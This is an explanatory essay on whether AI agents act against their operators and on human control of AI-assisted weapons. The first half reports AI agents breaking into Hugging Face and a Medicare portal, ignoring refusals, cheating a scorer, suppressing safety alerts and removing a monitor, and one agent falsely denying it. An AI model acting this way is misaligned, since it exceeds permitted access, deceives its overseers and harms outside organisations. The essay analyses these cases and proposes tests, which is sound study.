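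The experts and the public in Pew's study differed in their outlook on AI, but both wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives. Both also worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

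## Whether AI systems act against their operators' instructions

People who fear runaway AI and people who dismiss it disagree most about whether capable machines will work against their operators. In the late 2010s both sides had to argue mainly from theory. By late October 2026 OpenAI alone had published about twenty cases of its AI agents doing things nobody had authorised.

### From hypothetical danger to "warning shot"

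The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, treated loss of control as a hypothetical future danger. It found broad agreement that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but wide disagreement about whether loss of control was likely within several years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still concluded that current systems could not pose the risk, but found them improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models also recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them more often than before. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

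OpenAI's view changed more sharply. In September 2025, its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported no evidence that the company's deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of their own aims. Eleven months later, OpenAI called an attack by its own agents a "warning shot". The two statements are compatible because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the attack. But the attack showed that agents could already do things that many people had expected only from future systems.

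*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes what systems can do from how often and why they do it. The incidents of 2026 settled much of the debate about what systems can do, but why they do it is still disputed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026 as a test of hacking skill, in which OpenAI told tens of thousands of agents to break into assigned pieces of software and retrieve a hidden code from each. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research,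 an AI safety organisation.

The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on customers' data.

OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat. During training, the model had been rewarded for some answers it got by cheating, which may have made it more likely to cheat again. The agents also rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

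METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven were trying to get information about the program that would score their work, or access to it. Eighty-nine were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were trying more broadly to get passwords or access to shared systems. METR used an AI model to sort these aims and had no time to check the results closely, so the figures are approximate.

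Most of the agents already had the codes they needed, but they continued the attack because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task, so they had not simply misunderstood it. One agent's reasoning was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

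### The Medicare portal and other June cases

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in an internal test. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, refused some of its requests. The agent got around the refusals and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". In this respect the agent resembled the drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment.

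The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". This explanation leaves out why the agent ignored the refusals.

The company discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to notify the government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it did so by emailing a public mailbox.

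*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it. In another, an agent used cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to buy something it needed for a test, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both agents had considered whether their actions were ethical. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the work marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the agent could have been rewarded for breaking in.

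Other companies' models have done similar things. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic said in July its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems, and blamed a configuration error that gave the model internet access (Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026)). The error explains how the model could reach those systems, but not why it broke into them.

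### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interfered with the systems that watch for misbehaviour, which sceptics will find harder to explain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

In the case from 3 October, a researcher asked an agent to write test tasks based on staff feedback in Slack, a workplace chat program, and told it not to post messages there. When the monitoring system stalled, the agent first concluded, correctly, that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then reversed that conclusion and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its warnings.

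In the case from 6 October, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program's design from an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it removed the monitor to match the example. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

Neither case harmed an outside organisation, and OpenAI gave neither its highest severity rating. The company said both agents had considered keeping the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. It could not say whether this was "benign overpersistence or a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*.

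### Early signs or over-persistence

These cases can be read as early signs of the power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Bengio thinks a form of self-preservation may explain some AI behaviour, in a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*. He adds that models may also learn self-preservation by imitating human writing, where it is a common theme. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, warned in July that models would use "early forms of instrumental convergence" to finish a task even when this meant getting around their restrictions.

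On the other reading, the agents are tools that are too persistent because their training rewarded finished tasks. They kept working when they should have stopped or asked for help, and they interpreted unclear instructions in whatever way let them continue. This fits LeCun's view that bad behaviour comes from design mistakes, which engineers can correct.

The readings predict different things:

| | Early signs of seeking control | Over-persistence |
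|---|---|---|
| When agents break rules | Also on easy tasks, if more access might be useful later | Mostly on impossible or badly described tasks |
| What they remove | Monitoring more often than other obstacles | Whatever is in the way |
| Effect of rewarding agents for stopping or asking | Limited, and the behaviour may return in another form | Most cases disappear |
| More capable systems | Break rules more effectively and hide it better | Break rules less often if training improves, but can do more damage each time |

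Most of the evidence so far favours over-persistence as the immediate cause. The Hugging Face attack grew largely out of tasks that no model had solved. METR found that agents often planned to deceive the automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. In a repeat of the test, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product. A strong drive for control should not depend so much on the setting, unless agents behave better when they appear to be in public use.

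Some agents agreed to end their own runs early so that others could learn how the scorer worked. This is evidence against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's theory does not require one. One of these agents believed it could no longer pass its own task and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Neither a survival instinct nor his theory would predict that it would help the others. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks.

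The monitoring cases are the best evidence for the early-signs reading, because one agent had already understood its instruction correctly and the other had been explicitly told to leave the monitor alone. Over-persistence could still explain both cases, because in one the stalled monitor was holding up the work, and in the other the example the agent was copying had no monitor. The false denial could have been deliberate deception or one of the false statements that models often make about their own work.

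Over-persistence could also be dangerous. Omohundro's chess robot has no wish for power but never stops trying to win. If a much more capable agent pursued an impossible task as stubbornly as the Hugging Face attackers did, its operators might not care whether it had wanted control for its own sake or only as a means to finish the task. The sceptics' case therefore depends on whether developers can train agents out of this stubbornness faster than the agents become more capable.

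### Tests that could separate them

In the simplest of three kinds of test it plans, OpenAI would give agents pairs of tasks that differ only in what is blocking the work. For example, ordinary software might cause a delay in 1,000 runs, and a safety monitor might cause the same delay in another 1,000. If agents remove each about 50 times, they are probably just clearing obstacles. If they remove the software 50 times and the monitor 150 times, something about monitoring itself is causing the extra removals. Researchers could then explain the monitor's purpose to half the agents, to see whether the others removed it because they didn't understand why it mattered.

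The company also intends to restart agents many times from the moment just before they weakened the monitoring. An agent that weakens the monitoring in 1 of 1,000 restarts probably made a rare error, while one that weakens it in 600 has a strong tendency to do so in that situation. The third approach is to examine activity inside the model for signs of motives that its written reasoning leaves out.

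A good test result would be hard to interpret if the agents could detect that they were being tested. In 2025, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against deception, and the rate at which the model withheld or distorted information in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The company warned that some of the improvement might have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. Evidence from ordinary use would be more convincing, particularly if agents broke rules on tasks they could easily have completed honestly.

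Counts of reported incidents are a poor measure of how often AI systems disobey their operators. Common Dreams reported on a British study in which users' complaints about AI agents lying or disobeying rose almost fivefold in about six months. The researchers collected the complaints from the social network X, so the rise could partly reflect more people using agents or posting about them.

### What would make the same fault dangerous in a weapon

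None of these cases involved a weapon, and people regained control each time. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI later isolated the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. None of the cases was a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's strict definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

OpenAI did not regain control of the agents quickly. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the company's leaders did not understand what this meant. Staff closed one of the agents' routes to the internet in early July, and the agents found another within days.

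The same fault would matter in a military system only if an army used this kind of agent, which looks for new ways to complete a task. A gun like the Phalanx follows fixed rules, so it can hit the wrong target but will not search for a way around a refusal. The agent would also need a task it could not complete within its rules, and safeguards it could alter. It could reinterpret a written order not to fire more easily than it could get past a physical lock that only a person can open. Finally, the harm would have to come before anyone noticed the fault. OpenAI overlooked the Medicare breach for 54 days without serious consequences, but a mistaken strike can kill people within seconds.

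An over-persistent agent could cause harm without controlling a weapon. Suppose a commander asks a decision-support system for 20 targets by dawn, each checked for nearby civilians, and only 12 pass the check. The agent might skip the check for the other eight and report that all 20 had passed. An officer who personally approved every strike would still be relying on a false report, much like the user who asked about the monitor in October. A second check that the agent could not alter would catch the error, whatever the agent's motive, if the officer had time to wait for it.

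## Whether people keep control of weapons that use AI

Armies have used AI to find or attack targets in several wars since the late 2010s. Nobody has publicly documented a weapon that turned on its operators in these wars, but it is much harder to establish how much control the operators had. A wrecked drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and armies seldom publish records that would show which did.

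### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that in 2020 drones had "hunted down" retreating convoys and fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. They named one of the weapons as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives into its target and explodes, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. That May, news outlets around the world reported that a drone might have killed people without human orders for the first time.

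The UN report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. It does not say that one killed anybody, or how the experts knew that the drones had chosen their own targets. A drone that needs no data link could also be flying towards a target that a person chose before launch. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised an autonomous mode, but its chief executive said after the story made headlines that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to say this, and the experts never published evidence that would disprove it.

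### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies a drone by video link, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the target's image and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

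A person still chooses the target, so a drone like this is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. But if the link fails and a civilian car pulls up beside the marked truck, nobody can call off the attack.

It is less clear how often drones also choose targets. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale attacks on Russian forces without human oversight, and that it could recognise 64 kinds of military object. Ukrainian intelligence attributes a similar ability to the Russian V2U. Saker was describing its own product and Ukrainian intelligence an enemy's weapon, and neither provided a record of who chose a particular target.

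Turning a drone that needs a pilot's decision to attack into one that doesn't is a fairly small technical step. If the software can already recognise a tank and follow it, it only has to be set to attack the first one it finds. An army could therefore make the change with a software update, and someone inspecting the drone from outside would see no difference.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

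Israel's army has used a program called the Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza, and another, Lavender, to help identify suspected militants. Both are decision-support systems, because neither fires weapons. They matter mainly because of how many targets they can help produce. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that its AI-assisted targeting unit produced 100 targets a day during a short war in 2021, compared with the roughly 50 a year that officers had found before.

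Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. They said the program was right about 90 percent of the time in a sample that was checked, and that the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

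At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Confirming that a target is male would reveal the mistake if the program had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shared a militant's name.

The army disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person makes the final decision, but they differ over whether that person examines the target first. Outsiders cannot settle this without records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

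### The war with Iran

The US military has used AI to help it find targets since Project Maven, which Google employees protested against in 2018. During the 2026 war with Iran, it confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that news reports described extensive reliance on Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

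Neither the confirmation nor those reports show what Claude did in particular strikes. A model could support an operation by summarising intercepted messages, drafting a supply plan or ranking targets, and a mistake in ranking targets is far more likely to kill someone directly. No public evidence shows that Claude fired a weapon or chose a target by itself. But the assurance that humans make the final decisions does not show how carefully they make them, since it would be true even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on each one.

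### A contract with two exceptions

By the time of the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over what the military could do with Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the military used the model.

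That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without specifying how imperfect the alignment could be.

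Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to an account the court treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law meant for emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

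Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous ones in Ukraine vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also said that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve reliability. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, reports that, according to a person close to the company, models behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which in a weapon could cause friendly fire or unintended escalation.

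The same day, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesperson, said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, mass surveillance of Americans and using AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He said it only wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

When the deadline came, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation as a supply-chain risk on 4 March. OpenAI had meanwhile accepted the clause on lawful purposes. According to Rosen, it reportedly also obtained a prohibition on using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Pentagon gave OpenAI that it had refused Anthropic.

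### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon has a serious argument about democracy. Voters choose the government that commands the army. If an unelected supplier such as Anthropic can rule out operations that the law permits, it holds power over military decisions without answering for the results. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, calls this "a private veto over lawful operations". A practical worry is that a ship's defences could depend on a model whose maker had trained it not to take part in autonomous attacks. If the model refused to help during a missile attack, the crew could die because of a rule they had no part in making.

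Anthropic can answer that a manufacturer is entitled to say what its product cannot safely do, just as an aircraft maker can certify a plane up to a certain altitude without commanding the air force. The company had tested Claude and knew some of the ways it failed, and it offered to help the military move to another supplier. This argument applies better to weapons than to surveillance, which Anthropic opposed mainly because it thought the practice incompatible with democracy. That was a political judgment, so the complaint about a private veto is stronger there.

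If the Pentagon really did not want weapons without human involvement, keeping the restriction would have constrained it little at first. But Parnell's statement was not binding. Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine does not rule them out either, and "human involvement" is as vague as "meaningful human control". Anthropic therefore had good reason to want the limit in writing, as did the Pentagon to refuse if it wanted to remain free to use such weapons. Rosen thinks neither contracts nor internal policy can replace legislation, which Congress has not passed.

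### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of the first case. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. The judges weighed the "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

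The full rulings pointed in opposite directions too.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate how a product works |
| Whether Anthropic fits it | No, since the government had no real basis to expect sabotage | Yes, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive |
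| Whether the government punished free speech | Yes | No, it excluded a company that had refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the designation in force |

The rulings are compatible because they involve different laws, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but she objected to the attempt to punish Anthropic more widely for criticising the government.

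The courts also understood the technology differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it. The appeals judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They pointed to government users whose requests Claude had refused. In one such case, according to Lin's ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

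MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Anthropic feared that a weapon would engage the wrong target. Both fears arise because nobody can fully predict what the model will do. At the hearing in May, appeals judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

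These remarks help the Pentagon's legal case, but they also support Anthropic's engineering judgment, because a model too unpredictable to keep in the supply chain is surely too unpredictable to choose whom to kill. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same doubt applies to the rival models the military uses.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed the law to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would leave a contractor to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

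Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

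The two sides have not moved closer. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities". Michael complained that the company's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two uses at issue in court, and RedState reports that Anthropic does allow weapons development.

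### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

An international treaty could set limits that neither a company nor a single government could waive. The CCW talks began informally in 2014. States set up a formal group of government experts in 2016, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. At the CCW's Review Conference in 2021, states could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

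In 2023 the CCW's members told the experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts finished on 5 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that all 128 members accepted the text after talks led by the Netherlands. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that obeying international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with that law.

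Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on weakening the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version left out ethics and the design and development of weapons, and covered only humanitarian law instead of all international law. It also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts matter because a commander cannot judge whether an attack will be lawful without some idea of what the weapon will do. Anthropic had said that its own models lacked reliability. Human Rights Watch nevertheless thought the text was good enough to start negotiations.

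### The conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so at the next Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's summary of Reuters reporting.

Other counts of support are quite different. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them members of the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. This figure is the largest partly because the committee includes states that never joined the CCW, and partly because a state can vote for an "instrument" without promising to accept a binding one.

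Under majority voting, 70 of the CCW's 128 members would have been enough to start negotiations, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can stop them. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that campaigners accuse some states of "weaponizing" this rule. The rule has some merit, since a treaty that the largest military powers have accepted would restrain more weapons than one they ignored. But it also lets those powers attend every meeting without agreeing to anything, which is close to what has happened since 2014.

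The compromise came early on Saturday, after the final day overran. Anews reports that it gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The previous mandate went a little less far, asking only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

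NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that the mandate does not promise a treaty by 2028 and adds no new restrictions on weapons in the meantime. The experts might recommend a binding protocol that one government then blocks, or governments might settle for a political declaration. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW without the objectors, as states did with landmines in 1997. The countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably not join, so supporters would have to rely on the kind of stigma Bengio had in mind.

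### Which fear the record bears out

Nothing in this battlefield record supports the fear of runaway AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of the weapons in these wars are fairly simple, and no army has said that it lets AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face choose targets. The behavior of today's drones and targeting programs is little evidence of what more capable agents would do in their place.

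The fear that machines will do harm by obeying people has more support, although it is often hard to separate misuse from lawful killing that critics consider wrong. Abraham's sources said that commanders had allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender marked. If that is accurate, people set the limit, and the program supplied names quickly enough for them to apply it thousands of times. Even a perfectly aligned program would not have prevented those deaths, whether or not the strikes were lawful. The Israeli army says that it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike, as the law requires.

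The warning that human approval could become a formality has the most direct support, though mainly from one disputed account of one war. Armies could test it with figures they probably already have. For example, if a program recommended 1,000 targets, officers rejected only 10, and a later audit found that 100 of the recommendations were wrong, then the officers caught at most 10 of the mistakes and approved at least 90. A low rejection rate would not be worrying if the program were almost always right, so an army would have to publish both the rejection rate and the program's error rate. None of the armies in these wars has done so.

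Neither the contract dispute nor the Geneva talks would do much about this problem. Anthropic's restriction, Parnell's assurance and the proposed treaty all concern weapons that act without a person, whereas a program like Lavender still has a person approve each target. The September text says that obeying the law requires human judgment. If states agreed by 2028 that this requirement also covers software that proposes targets, a hurried approval might count as a violation, but several of them were narrowing the text in September.
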